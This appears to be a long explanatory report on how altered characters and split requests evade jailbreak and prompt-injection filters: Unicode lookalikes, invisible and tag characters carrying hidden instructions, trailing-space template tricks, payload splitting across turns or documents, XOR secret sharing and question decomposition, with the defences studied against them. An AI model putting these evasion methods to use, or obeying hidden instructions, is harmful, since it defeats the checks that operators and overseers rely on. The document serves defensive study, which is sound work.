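A search found no study that tests JSON escaping separately from other changes, so there is little evidence of what it does on its own. Studies of wrapping don't provide that evidence, because wrapping changes a request's structure and often its wording but leaves most letters as they are.

The closest comparison is Zhang and colleagues' test of lookalike letters, where the template caused most of the drop in the harm gap for Llama and the letters caused most of it for Qwen. The template also mattered most for Tülu 3 8B, accounting for 28 of the 37 points it lost. Mistral 7B showed no clear effect from the template, but altering the letters reduced its gap from 48 points to 27.

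A test of JSON escaping would have the same problem if the model read an explanation of the notation before the escaped request. The test would then also need unescaped requests, both harmful and harmless, after the same explanation.

Results for one set of altered characters don't reliably predict results for another. Llama's harm gap disappeared with lookalike letters, but Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones when Zhang and colleagues used Unicode's mathematical bold letters. JSON escapes differ from both because they replace each letter with six ordinary characters instead of one unusual character.

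## Unicode lookalikes, invisible characters and inserted junk

A JSON parser converts every escape sequence by a fixed rule, so a filter that runs after the parser receives plain letters. Odd Unicode characters are harder to convert back. If a customer types "teapot" with a Cyrillic е, the parser doesn't change the е, because it is a real letter that millions of people use. The filter and the model both receive the Cyrillic letter.

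Unicode contains more than 150,000 characters. Many look alike, take up no space on the screen or combine with a neighbouring character. A filter's developer has to decide which to convert, delete or leave in place.

### Five kinds of altered text

Lookalike letters such as the Cyrillic е are also called homoglyphs. Four of the six letters in "teapot" (e, a, p and o) have Cyrillic twins, so a customer can spell the word in 16 ways that look the same on most screens. Fraudsters also use homoglyphs to imitate web addresses, according to *Data interference* (2025), a study of how such characters distort searches in large text collections.

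Styled letters are complete alphabets with their own code points, such as bold letters for mathematics and the full-width letters used in Japanese typesetting. *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension* (Daniel and Pal, 2024) lists two dozen sets, including circled, superscript and Gothic letters. Many social media users decorate their names with styled letters.

Invisible characters affect how the surrounding text is laid out. The zero-width space, U+200B, marks a place where a line may break, which is useful in languages such as Khmer that don't put spaces between words. Others control whether two letters join or which way the text runs.

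Combining marks are accents with their own code points. The mark U+0301 after an e produces é, and a writer can stack several marks on one letter.

The last and simplest kind puts ordinary spaces and symbols in the wrong places, as in `t#e#a#p#o#t` or "tea pot". *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) examined inserting and deleting spaces to evade hate-speech classifiers, years before chat assistants were common. A word of n letters can be split in two at n − 1 places, so "teapot" has five such spellings. The possible spellings multiply with every word in a sentence, so a developer cannot put them all in the training data.

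### What one extra character does to the tokens

A toy tokeniser might have a vocabulary of "teapot", "tea", "pot", "st", "ea", the single English letters and the hyphen. It turns "teapot" into one token and "tea-pot" into three, "tea", "-" and "pot". If a user replaces the e in "teapot" with its Cyrillic lookalike, the tokeniser produces "t", an unknown character, "a" and "pot".

Some tokenisers replace every character missing from their vocabulary with the same "unknown" token. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automatic fact-checkers, describes how lookalikes and invisible characters turn into unknown tokens or the wrong word pieces, often in the words that matter most to the claim. Many newer tokenisers instead represent a missing character by the bytes that store it (two for the Cyrillic е). This loses no information, but the network receives a sequence that was rare in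 its training data instead of the familiar token.

That can be enough to stop a small classifier from recognizing the word. It learned in training that the token "teapot" is strong evidence of a forbidden question. The sequence "t", an unknown token, "a", "pot" may never have appeared in its training data, and those tokens have little effect on its prediction.

A large language model has more information for working out an altered word. Its training text included typing errors, badly scanned books and decorated usernames, and it can use the rest of the sentence. For example, few words fit the gap in "How do I get tea stains out of a t?apot?"

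Daniel and Pal's 2024 tests give a rough picture of how this ability varied. They sent a range of models the question "Can you understand me?" written in the different alphabets. Llama 2 70B took the question in one alphabet to be about linear algebra, because mathematicians use that style of letter for sets of numbers. Phi-3 Mini, a small model, replied with a list of countries when the question used letters that also form flag emoji. GPT-4 read and wrote the alphabets easily. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the smaller commercial models, did the same with many of them, so size alone did not determine the result.

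### How the tokeniser can decide whether a filter is fooled

Tokenisers also differ in how they choose between possible divisions of a word. Three methods are common, and the misspelling "steapot" shows the difference with the same toy vocabulary:

- WordPiece starts at the left and takes the longest piece it can find. It takes "st", then "ea", then "pot".
- Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with single letters and joins pairs in an order that it learned from the frequency of pairs in its training text. The pair s and t is very common in English, so it probably joins first. The t is then no longer free to become part of "teapot", and the result is again "st", "ea", "pot".
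- Unigram gives every piece a probability and chooses the division with the highest product. Suppose "s" and "st" each have a probability of 1 in 100, "ea" 1 in 200, "pot" 1 in 500 and "teapot" 1 in 1,000. The division "s", "teapot" then scores 1 in 100,000, and "st", "ea", "pot" scores 1 in 10 million. Unigram picks the first.

A classifier with a Unigram tokeniser would therefore still receive "teapot" as a single token, after a stray "s", while the other two classifiers would not receive that token.

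*TokenBreak* (2025) found this pattern in nine text classifiers. Small changes to words never fooled the classifiers with Unigram tokenisers, had low to moderate success against those with BPE, and worked best against those with WordPiece. The main model or a human reader could still understand the altered text. A model's family usually determines its tokeniser, so a developer can check which kind a filter uses before choosing it.

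The paper also tested an added layer of protection, which cut the attack's mean success rate from 33.09% to 12.63%. Unigram is not a general defense either, since *TokenBreak* mentions a different attack aimed at models that use it.

### Six filters against altered characters

Hackett and colleagues tested a much wider range of changes. They applied twelve kinds of character change to prompt injections and jailbreaks and counted how often each of six filters passed the result as harmless. The average pass rate across the twelve changes ranged from 20.26% for one filter on prompt injections to 91.67% for another on jailbreaks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, the only one of the six that outsiders could not download and inspect, passed 71.98% of the altered injections and 60.15% of the altered jailbreaks.

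Two of the six filters were versions of one product from the security company Protect AI, released in November 2023 and April 2024. The first let through 77.32% of the altered prompt injections and the second 20.26%. Both were built on the same small language model, DeBERTa-v3, which has a Unigram tokeniser. The tokeniser therefore cannot explain the improvement, which probably came from different training. The first version's poor result also shows that Unigram gives only narrow protection. It helps when a stray letter leaves the forbidden word intact, but not when the word's own letters have changed.

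These figures count the filters' mistakes, not harmful answers, and some of the twelve changes may have made the text impossible for the main model to interpret. The study counts a missed prompt as an evasion even if the filter would have missed it in plain form. Hackett and colleagues began telling the vendors about the weaknesses in February 2024 and published in April 2025, so the products may have changed since.

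### What normalisation repairs

The usual remedy is normalisation, which rewrites different encodings of the same text into one standard form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four such forms, based on two kinds of equivalence.

Canonical equivalence covers character sequences that should always look and behave the same, such as é as a single character and e followed by a combining accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that represent the same letter or symbol in different styles, such as a full-width t and an ordinary one.

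NFC and NFD use only the first kind, so they leave full-width letters alone. NFKC and NFKD use both. The forms ending in C join a letter and its accent into one character where they can, while those ending in D separate them.

The table shows what NFKC does to each kind of change.

| Change | Example | After NFKC | Rule still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | `ｔｅａｐｏｔ` | `teapot` | none |
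| Lookalike letter | `tеapot`, with a Cyrillic е | no change | replace lookalikes from a table |
| Invisible character | `tea<U+200B>pot` | no change | delete the character |
| Combining mark | `te<U+0301>apot` | `téapot` | separate the accent and delete it |
| Stray symbols | `t#e#a#p#o#t` | no change | delete symbols inside words |

NFKC doesn't change the Cyrillic е because it is a different letter from the Latin e, though the two look alike. It doesn't change the last example because none of the four forms alters text in ASCII, the 128 basic characters that include the English alphabet and common punctuation. Some styled letters also stay the same, such as the small capitals in `ᴛᴇᴀᴘᴏᴛ`, because Unicode defines no plain equivalent for them.

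*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested the combined rules with detectors of AI-written text rather than jailbreak filters, but the altered characters are the same. The cleaning program removed zero-width characters, replaced lookalikes using a table of 47 pairs and then applied NFKC. Each step repaired only the kind of change it targeted. The program restored 97% of documents with inserted zero-width characters byte for byte. One detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of such documents as AI-written before cleaning and 1% after.

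Normalising text with lookalike letters restored detection to between 86% and 104% of its level on unaltered text. Normalisation only restores characters, so it can't undo paraphrasing, and recovery ranged from 16% to 91% on one set of altered documents that also had some words swapped for others.

When a developer applies the rules also matters. An early version of *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of AI-written text, normalised both its training data and the documents it judged. Normalising the training data removed the altered examples from which the classifier could have learned. The final version trains on raw text and normalises only the documents it judges. A developer training a jailbreak filter on altered prompts would face the same choice.

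### How far a table of lookalikes can go

Forty-seven pairs cover only the most common lookalikes. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) provides a far larger table and a method for using it. A program separates accents from letters, deletes invisible characters and replaces each remaining character with the representative of its group of lookalikes, which produces the string's "skeleton". If two strings have the same skeleton, a reader could mistake one for the other.

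The café's filter could compare skeletons and find "teapot" in all 16 spellings. But skeletons are useful only for comparison, because converting text to them also changes ordinary characters. The digit 1 becomes the letter l, so "11 teapots" turns into "ll teapots", and a classifier trained on ordinary sentences would do worse on such text. The problem is worse in Russian, where the word сор ("litter") becomes "cop" because all its letters have Latin lookalikes.

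*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) also recommends, among other defences, checking for words that mix alphabets. This check would catch every lookalike spelling of "teapot", because the letter t has no close Cyrillic lookalike and has to stay Latin. But it would miss "scope" spelled entirely in Cyrillic as ѕсоре, which is one of the Unicode Consortium's own examples. The consortium also warns that checking whether a word could have a lookalike in another alphabet is likely to flag many legitimate words.

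### Who pays for the cleaning

Deleting invisible characters can change or misspell words in languages that use them. The zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, keeps apart two letters that would otherwise connect. The Unicode Consortium gives a Persian example in which the same six letters mean "names of" without this character and "a letter" with it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is also misspelled without it. In Sinhala, the name Sri Lanka needs a different character, the zero-width joiner, U+200D. Without it, the first syllable takes a form that readers find unacceptable.

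Emoji use the joiner too. The astronaut emoji is a person, a joiner and a rocket, so a filter that deletes the joiner splits it into a person and a rocket. Unicode tags, which are also invisible, specify the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. Without the tags, all three become a plain black flag.

Some software deletes these characters anyway. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, strips U+200B through U+200D, a range that includes both joiners, from untrusted text. The Unicode Consortium describes a less strict rule that permits a joiner only between letters whose appearance it can change. It wrote the rule for identifiers such as usernames and web addresses, so a filter for whole messages would also need exceptions for emoji.

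Removing accents and converting styled letters can also change a text's meaning. A rule that strips accents turns the Spanish *papá* (dad) into *papa* (potato). NFKC turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so 10² becomes 102, and it changes 1¼ litres to 11/4 litres. The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

As with JSON escapes, an operator can avoid most of this damage by cleaning only the filter's copy. The main model then answers the Spanish customer's question about her father, even if the filter's copy was about a potato. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) proposes checking both the raw and the cleaned version, raising an alert when cleaning has removed invisible or control characters, and testing whether the filter's tokeniser and the main model's treat such characters alike. The alert would need to allow for invisible characters in Persian text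 and emoji, or it would flag the café's ordinary customers. Other detectors measure the number of characters per token, which tends to be unusually low in altered text.

### Reverse CAPTCHA and messages nobody can see

Invisible characters can carry a complete message as well as break up a visible word. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested whether language models would find and obey such messages. The name comes from the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, and this test is the reverse because only a program can pass it.

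The 30 visible questions were ordinary trivia. The hidden instruction was to give a different answer, and Graves counted a response as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. The first of his two encodings writes each letter as eight zero-width characters, using one character for 0 and another for 1, so "teapot" takes 48. The second uses Unicode tags, which include an invisible counterpart for each basic character, so "teapot" takes only six.

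The models also received one of four levels of help:

- no hint that anything was hidden
- a note in the system prompt naming the code points and saying that they encoded an instruction
- the complete rules for decoding
- the complete rules, with the hidden message telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions

Graves tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a tool for running Python code, and graded 8,308 outputs. The table gives the share of compliant responses, averaged over both encodings and all four levels.

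| Model | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

With the tool, a model could write a short program to decode the characters instead of working them out token by token. But the averages don't show how much compliance depended on the hints. Without hints, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time when it had no tools, and compliance ranged from 0% to 11% with tools.

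The more effective encoding also differed between models. With tools and either of the first two hints, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction written in tags but only 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed 69% to 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of those in tags. Graves suspects the cause is a difference between the companies' tokenisers or training data, but did not inspect either.

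He designed the test with prompt injection in mind. A stranger who plants hidden text in a web page usually cannot add decoding rules to the system prompt, so the low figures without hints are the relevant ones for that attack. Someone attempting a jailbreak can explain the encoding in the message itself, so the results with hints come closer to that case. They still don't give a jailbreak rate, because the hidden instructions were harmless and a model that decodes a harmful one may refuse it. Both companies have since released newer models.

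The code tool creates a second problem for the café. The input filter runs before the model decodes anything, and the plain text first appears in the tool's output, so a system that checks only the customer's message and the final answer misses it. Graves suggests watching for code that decodes Unicode, as well as stripping tags and suspicious runs of zero-width characters from the input. He too warns against deleting every zero-width character.

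### Why a broken word can weaken a refusal

Wei and colleagues supposed but could not confirm that refusal training contained few disguised requests. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) looked for such requests in three public datasets of the kind used for refusal training. They found no prompts with deliberately broken or altered words among 30,000 examples. In a trial, their scanner caught nearly all heavily altered prompts but only 30% of those with three inserted spaces, so it could have missed a few mild cases. They could not check the training data of the models they tested because it is private.

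They then examined five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Breaking up the words that made a request recognisably harmful shifted the models' first word from refusal towards compliance for at least 80% of the requests they had been inclined to refuse. Only about half of these shifts led to a harmful answer, since a model can start to comply and still say nothing dangerous. The models could still read many of the broken words, completing 30% to 60% of them correctly.

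Unicode changes that left the important words intact had less than half the effect of changes that split them. This suggests that losing a word's usual token matters more than having odd characters in the text. Before refusal training, three of these models showed hardly any tendency to refuse, so the signal that a split word disrupts comes from that training.

Li, Wu and Liu tried to teach the models to refuse altered requests by retraining them on broken-up harmful prompts paired with refusals. In three of the five model families, this stopped most of the attacks but raised refusals of harmless prompts by 19 to 61 percentage points. The models had become more cautious in general, as Llama 3.1 8B was with lookalike letters. A second method, which trained the models on comparisons between better and worse answers, did not reliably protect them.

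### A single space at the end of the template

An extra character can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the request itself is unchanged. Before the model receives a message, software places it in a template with the system prompt and labels that show who is speaking. The template ends with the label that opens the assistant's turn. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, discovered the effect when they accidentally left a space after that label in another experiment.

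They repeated the mistake on purpose with 100 harmful requests. Adding the space raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 3% to 100% for Vicuna 7B, from 1% to 92% for the original Llama 7B, from 21% to 58% for Mistral 7B, and from 0% to 37% for the much larger Qwen2 72B. Llama 2 stayed at 0%, and Llama 3 8B rose only to 3%.

Lin and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. When they checked 80 answers by hand, the method had classified 74 correctly. The models are now old, and the café's customers could not have used the trick because their messages go into the middle of the template. People who run a model themselves could use it, and developers could trigger it by accident with a typing error. The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo through a service that lets developers begin the model's answer.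 In these models, the space did not raise the rate of harmful answers, but some other single characters did.

The proposed explanation starts with how tokenisers treat spaces. They usually attach a space to the word that follows, so " pot" with its space is one token, and a space is rarely a token by itself. Lin and colleagues tokenised 10,000 samples of web text to see where lone spaces occur. For five of the six tokenisers they compared, a number followed the lone space at least 96% of the time. When the input ends with a lone space, a model may therefore predict a number, begin a numbered list and fill it in instead of refusing, since refusals rarely begin with "1."

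Some models behaved as this predicts. Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral never began their answers with a number under the normal template, but did so between 82% and 98% of the time with the extra space. The original Llama fits less well, because its first token was a space in both conditions, yet its rate of harmful answers rose by 91 points. A number may have followed the space, but the test recorded only the first token.

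Lin and colleagues based a test of this idea on Llama 2, which normally begins its answers with a space. They suspected that its later training had made a lone space in that position familiar. They trained two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 ordinary instructions, adding a space before each example for only one copy. With the extra space in the template, the copy trained without spaces gave harmful answers to 99% of the requests, compared with 23% for the other. Punctuation marks could still make the copy trained with spaces answer harmful requests.

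## Splitting a request into fragments that the model joins

A stray symbol inside "teapot" leaves the six letters in order in one message, so a program can recover the word by deleting the symbol. In fragmentation, the customer supplies "tea" in one place and "pot" in another and asks the model to join them. Each piece is an ordinary word, so there is no reason to filter it out. The forbidden word appears only after the model joins the pieces.

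### From malware to chat prompts

Malware writers have long split their programs into parts that each look harmless to a scanner. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*. They argued that a model that follows instructions well behaves much like a computer program. It can store text under a name, join two pieces, carry out steps in order and choose between steps according to a condition. These abilities allow it to rebuild a split request.

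Kang and colleagues tried 25 requests for text such as scams and hate speech on OpenAI's models. They report that splitting worked for 92% of the requests that OpenAI's defences normally stopped. That is only 11 of 12 requests, because the other 13 got through in plain form. OpenAI then blocked many of the specific prompts, but modified versions still worked when the paper came out. The company has since replaced the models.

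The paper's term for the technique, *payload splitting*, spread through the HackAPrompt competition of 2023. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) report in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* that more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts for it. Competitors tried to make one of three models print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. Some of the ten challenges blocked a word in the set phrase, much as the café blocks "teapot". In their catalogue of 29 techniques, the organisers credit payload splitting to Kang and colleagues and list two other names for it, "token smuggling" and "fragmentation concatenation attack". The competition's overall success rates combine all techniques, so they don't show how well splitting worked.

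One challenge used fragmentation as a defence by putting a backslash before every character a competitor typed, which broke the words into single letters. According to Schulhoff and colleagues, the models had great difficulty understanding the input, let alone following instructions in it, although competitors eventually solved the challenge. An attacker who cuts a request into smaller pieces faces the same problem, because the request is useless if the model can't reassemble it.

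### Where the pieces can be

An attacker can put all the pieces in one message, as in `"tea" + "pot"`, so the input filter receives every piece along with the instruction to join them. The café's word list misses the split word, but a classifier misses it only if it fails to infer the joined text.

The pieces can also arrive in separate turns of a conversation. For example, a customer asks the café's assistant to remember the word "tea", then the word "pot", and then to join the words and explain how to clean the object they name. A filter that checks each message separately finds three harmless messages, but the model can assemble the full request by the third turn.

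Finally, the pieces can be in separate documents that a system later combines. Suppose the café's software scans each customer review as it arrives and once a week pastes all the reviews into one prompt for the model to summarise. Someone could spread an instruction to recommend a particular teapot shop over three reviews, so that no single review looks like an instruction. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to AI systems that act through tools, gives a similar example. A recruitment assistant joins or summarises texts that contain scattered pieces of an instruction to rate a candidate highly regardless of qualifications.

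This last kind is usually prompt injection, since the victims are the people running the system. As with JSON escapes, a fairly simple partial remedy is for the software to scan the text in the form the model will receive, which here means the combined prompt as well as each document.

*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) examines a related problem in image generators. It studies picture stories whose hateful meaning comes from the sequence, so checking a single prompt or image is not enough. The paper recommends that providers keep the user's prompts in order and judge their combined meaning before generating each new image.

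In *decomposition*, the user puts the pieces together, rather than the AI system as in the cases above. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who turns a forbidden question into several complete, innocent-looking ones, then collects the answers and combines them outside the system. A customer of the café could ask what removes tea stains from glazed pottery, how to clean a narrow spout, and whether vinegar damages glaze. No message contains "teapot" or a piece of the word, and the assistant never writes instructions for cleaning a teapot. Strictly speaking, this is not a jailbreak, because the model answers only questions that its rules allow.

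The table shows how much text a check has to cover in each case before it has all the pieces.

| Method | Who combines the pieces | What the check must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments in one message | the model | that message |
| Fragments across turns | the model | the conversation |
| Fragments across documents | the application and the model | the combined prompt |
| Decomposition | the user | everything the user has asked, perhaps in several conversations |

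### Why scoring each message separately fails

A per-message filter scores each message separately, from 0 to 1, and blocks any that score above a threshold of, say, 0.5. Suppose it would give "teapot" a score of 0.99, but gives "tea" 0.01 and "pot" 0.02. If a user sends "tea" and "pot" in separate messages, both pass, and the filter never scores "teapot" because no single message contains it.

Adding or averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem, because each word is harmless and scores low, and the scores don't record which words were combined. "Tea" gets 0.01 whether the next message is "pot" or "bag", and "pot" gets 0.02 whether the previous message was "tea" or "flower".

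An attacker can, in principle, split a message so that a filter cannot guess the missing part from the piece it has, as a cleverer filter might with an ordinary split. For example, a computer stores the letter t as eight binary digits, or bits, 01110100. The attacker generates eight random bits, for instance by tossing a coin, and combines the two rows with XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same.

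| | Bits |
|---|---|
| The letter t | 01110100 |
| Random share | 10110011 |
| XOR of the two | 11000111 |

The attacker sends the random share in one message and the second share, the XOR result, in another. Anyone with both shares can XOR them to recover 01110100, the letter t.

The random share contains no information about the letter because the attacker generated it without using the letter. The second share, 11000111, contains none either. If the letter had been p, which is 01110000, a random share of 10110111 would have produced the same second share. For every possible letter, exactly one of the 256 possible random shares produces 11000111, and the coin tosses made all 256 equally likely. The chance of getting 11000111 is therefore 1 in 256 whatever the letter is.

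A filter that receives only one share, such as 11000111, can't improve on the guess it would have made without it. If t was twice as likely as p before the message arrived, it is still twice as likely afterward. A larger model or more computing time would not help, because the missing information isn't in the message.

The proof holds only if the attacker uses fresh random bits for every letter, or 48 bits for "teapot". If the attacker used the same eight bits each time, the first and last letters would both become 11000111, and the filter could detect that the word begins and ends with the same letter. Cryptographers call this method of splitting a message *secret sharing*.

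The proof also applies only to a filter that receives one share. A filter that receives both shares has all the information, but it must still determine that the rows need to be XORed, and it needs enough computing power to do whatever decoding the model can do.

### What real fragments give away

Pieces of ordinary language reveal much more about the whole than random bits do. "Tea" could be the start of "teach", "team" or "tease", but a word that starts with "teap" is almost certainly "teapot". Longer fragments reveal even more. A filter that receives "How do I get limescale out of the spout of my tea" can identify the topic without the next message. The attacker has to cut the request so that each piece is still ambiguous, and every extra cut gives the model more to join.

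The attacker must also tell the model to join the pieces. Two rows of random bits are meaningless without that instruction, which has to pass through the filter in readable form. A filter could look for such instructions, but blocking every request that contains one would cause many false positives, because programmers often join pieces of text, office workers combine first names and surnames in spreadsheets, and teachers set word puzzles. A system could instead check the rest of the conversation more carefully when such an instruction appears.

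As with other mutations, an undisguised answer may also give the request away, particularly since a model often writes out the reassembled question first.

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues reported that, in Anthropic's own testing, *reconstruction attacks* had got past the separate input and output classifiers of the company's earlier system. These attacks scatter a harmful request through a longer, harmless text and have the model reassemble it and, if necessary, disguise its answer too. Often the attack became detectable once the model began to respond, because the reassembled text resembled ciphers that the input classifier had been trained to block. By then the input classifier had passed the request, and the output classifier was checking the answer on its own. Anthropic has since moved to an exchange classifier.

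The attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPQA Diamond, in plain form and under two attacks that combined fragmentation with disguised answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other, where guessing would score about 25%. The results don't separate the effects of splitting the question and disguising the answer. The researchers worried that the gap between the two attacks meant attackers could find others that reduce the model's abilities less.

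### The price of reading the whole conversation

A filter that reads the entire conversation receives all the pieces, but it has far more text to process. Suppose a conversation has 50 turns of 200 tokens each, counting both the message and the answer. A filter that reads each turn once processes 10,000 tokens. One that rereads the conversation from the beginning after every turn processes 200 + 400 + 600 + ... + 10,000 = 255,000 tokens, about 25 times as many. The filter can avoid much of this repetition by storing its work on earlier turns.

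A small filter such as Llama Prompt Guard 2 can still miss a split request if it scores a long conversation in segments, because "tea" can fall in one segment and "pot" in another. This can happen even when both pieces are in a single long message.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that needs less computation. It condenses each turn into a compact numerical summary. A lightweight second stage compares the summaries and goes back to the details of a turn when needed. On a test of 14,038 conversations, the detector had an F1 score of 0.9394. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The best alternative in the test, Claude Opus 4.7, scored about 0.07 lower and had twice the false positive rate.

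Hu and colleagues work for Zscaler, a security company, and tested their own design. An F1 score also depends on how common attacks are in the test, and attacks are far rarer in real traffic.

A longer text also gives innocent pieces more chances to fit together by accident. If a customer types "I'd like a green tea" and then "Pot of jam too, please", a program that joins the messages and ignores spaces and capitals will find "teapot". A good classifier would avoid this mistake, but it still has to judge whether two distant remarks belong to the same request. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* advises operators to set the threshold by comparing how bad it is to miss a harmful story with how bad it is to flag a harmless one.

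### Filters and models that have every piece and still miss the harm

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares filters that read several turns together, including a small version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and another open filter, Qwen3Guard. It measures them by AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect filter would score 1.

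Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 both scored close to 1 on artificial conversations. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 but Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.695. The paper's own detector, CRA-Net, scored 0.919 after training on artificial conversations alone. Since all three had access to the context, the differences must come from how well they used it.

Differences in length can distort tests of this kind, as they did for Zhang and colleagues' probe. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* excluded one existing dataset from its main comparison for that reason.

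The main model also reads the whole conversation, but this doesn't always help it refuse. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tested three models on the same harmful goals, first with the whole goal in a single message and then over several turns. In the longer conversations, a program played the user and wrote each message in response to the model's last answer. All three models gave much more harmful answers in these conversations. Models that had seemed safe in single-message tests became considerably more likely to help.

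This result could simply reflect the extra text or the extra attempts. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *SoK*, a review of multi-turn jailbreaks, for two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker escalates the conversation gradually, and in the other, changes strategy after each refusal. They found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the turns than on the length of the conversation or the number of queries.

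These studies are only indirect evidence about fragmentation, because their attacks mostly consist of complete messages that lead step by step towards a harmful request. A customer who splits "teapot" sends pieces that mean little until the model joins them. A filter that detects a conversation moving towards a dangerous topic might still miss a word split over two turns, and a program that joins messages and searches for forbidden words would not catch gradual escalation.

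### Detecting questions that the user combines

Decomposition can defeat a filter that reads the whole conversation, because the attacker can ask each question in a separate conversation. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish checks on a single turn, on a whole conversation, and on several conversations that the provider has linked. Only the last kind can detect an attack spread over separate conversations. They base this conclusion on an analysis of how such attacks work, since their experiments covered only attacks within one conversation.

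Glukhov and colleagues argue that the usual way of testing safety misses the danger. A typical jailbreak study asks whether the model produced a forbidden answer. They ask instead how much the attacker learned. Their test uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. The attacker is a small language model that gives the correct option a probability p before it consults a larger, protected model and q afterwards. The leak of information is

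leak = q × log(q / p)

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the correct answer now seems to the attacker. Multiplying it by q keeps the leak small if the attacker still doubts the answer. With natural logarithms, a ninefold rise in probability gives a leak of 1.98 if it is from 0.1 to 0.9, but only 0.02 if it is from 0.001 to 0.009.

When Llama Guard 3 checked the larger model's inputs and outputs, decomposition leaked more on average than an automated jailbreak method in all four comparisons, though one difference was small enough to be due to chance. Decomposition also triggered the filter less often.

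Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that guarantees a limit on this leakage must make the model less useful to honest users. In the café example, the assistant could only keep a determined customer from learning how to clean a teapot by withholding advice about glaze from people with vases and advice about spouts from people with watering cans.

Detection is an alternative to withholding answers. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps to judge a user's history instead of single prompts. They built a set of difficult biology questions that well-protected models refuse and had a small model break them into sub-questions. They also broke up questions from an existing test that leading models answer freely. A detector then had to tell which set each sub-question came from.

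The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 detected single sub-questions only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for ordinary jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples from the same attacks raised the AUC to 0.76 for sub-questions and 0.89 for ordinary jailbreak prompts. Defenders would not normally have examples from the attacker's own method, and even with this advantage, the sub-questions were still harder to detect.

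Part of the difficulty is that a sub-question counted as harmful if it came from a harmful question, even if its own wording was innocent. The low scores may therefore be due less to the filter than to how little evidence of harm a single prompt contained.

Brown and colleagues first had the detector judge each user by their most recent prompts, up to about a hundred. An attacker can defeat this by asking enough harmless questions in between to push the revealing ones out of that set. Their second method scores every prompt and keeps each user's 30 most suspicious ones, however old. A model then reads those 30 together and decides whether the user is misusing the system.

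With this method, the trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The smaller model gained little from the extra context, perhaps because it was less able to connect the prompts.

Harmless questions in between still raised the false positive rate considerably for every detector in the study. The method also chooses which prompts to keep by their individual scores. If a user has sent hundreds of prompts, a sub-question that looks innocent may not be among the 30 it keeps.

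The attack still worked against strong refusal training. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly, mainly because it refused the rest. With the best decomposition method, the attacker got 50.6% right, while the small model alone did about as well as guessing.

Finally, the provider has to know which prompts come from the same person. Brown and colleagues assume that each user has a stable account, but acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts to avoid detection. If a customer asks about glaze from one account and spouts from another, each account's history looks as harmless as a single message.

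## Why a fast filter cannot decode everything the model can

A filter that receives both halves of a split word has all the information it needs, as in the XOR example, but it must still decode the word. It can fail because it lacks the ability to do so, or because it must classify the request before it could finish.

### Lacking the skill or lacking the time

Suppose a customer writes to the café's assistant in Morse code. A small classifier that has never processed Morse can't read it, but the café can fix that by training the classifier on Morse or running a decoder first. Now suppose the customer hides "teapot" behind a chain of 5,000 sums, each of which needs the result of the one before. The classifier may be able to do each sum, but not all 5,000 within the 50 milliseconds that the café allows per message. More training helps only if there is a shortcut to the final result.

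Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, call the first problem capability asymmetry and the second resource asymmetry. To tell them apart, they suggest giving the filter unlimited time. If it still can't read the text, it lacks the skill and not just the time.

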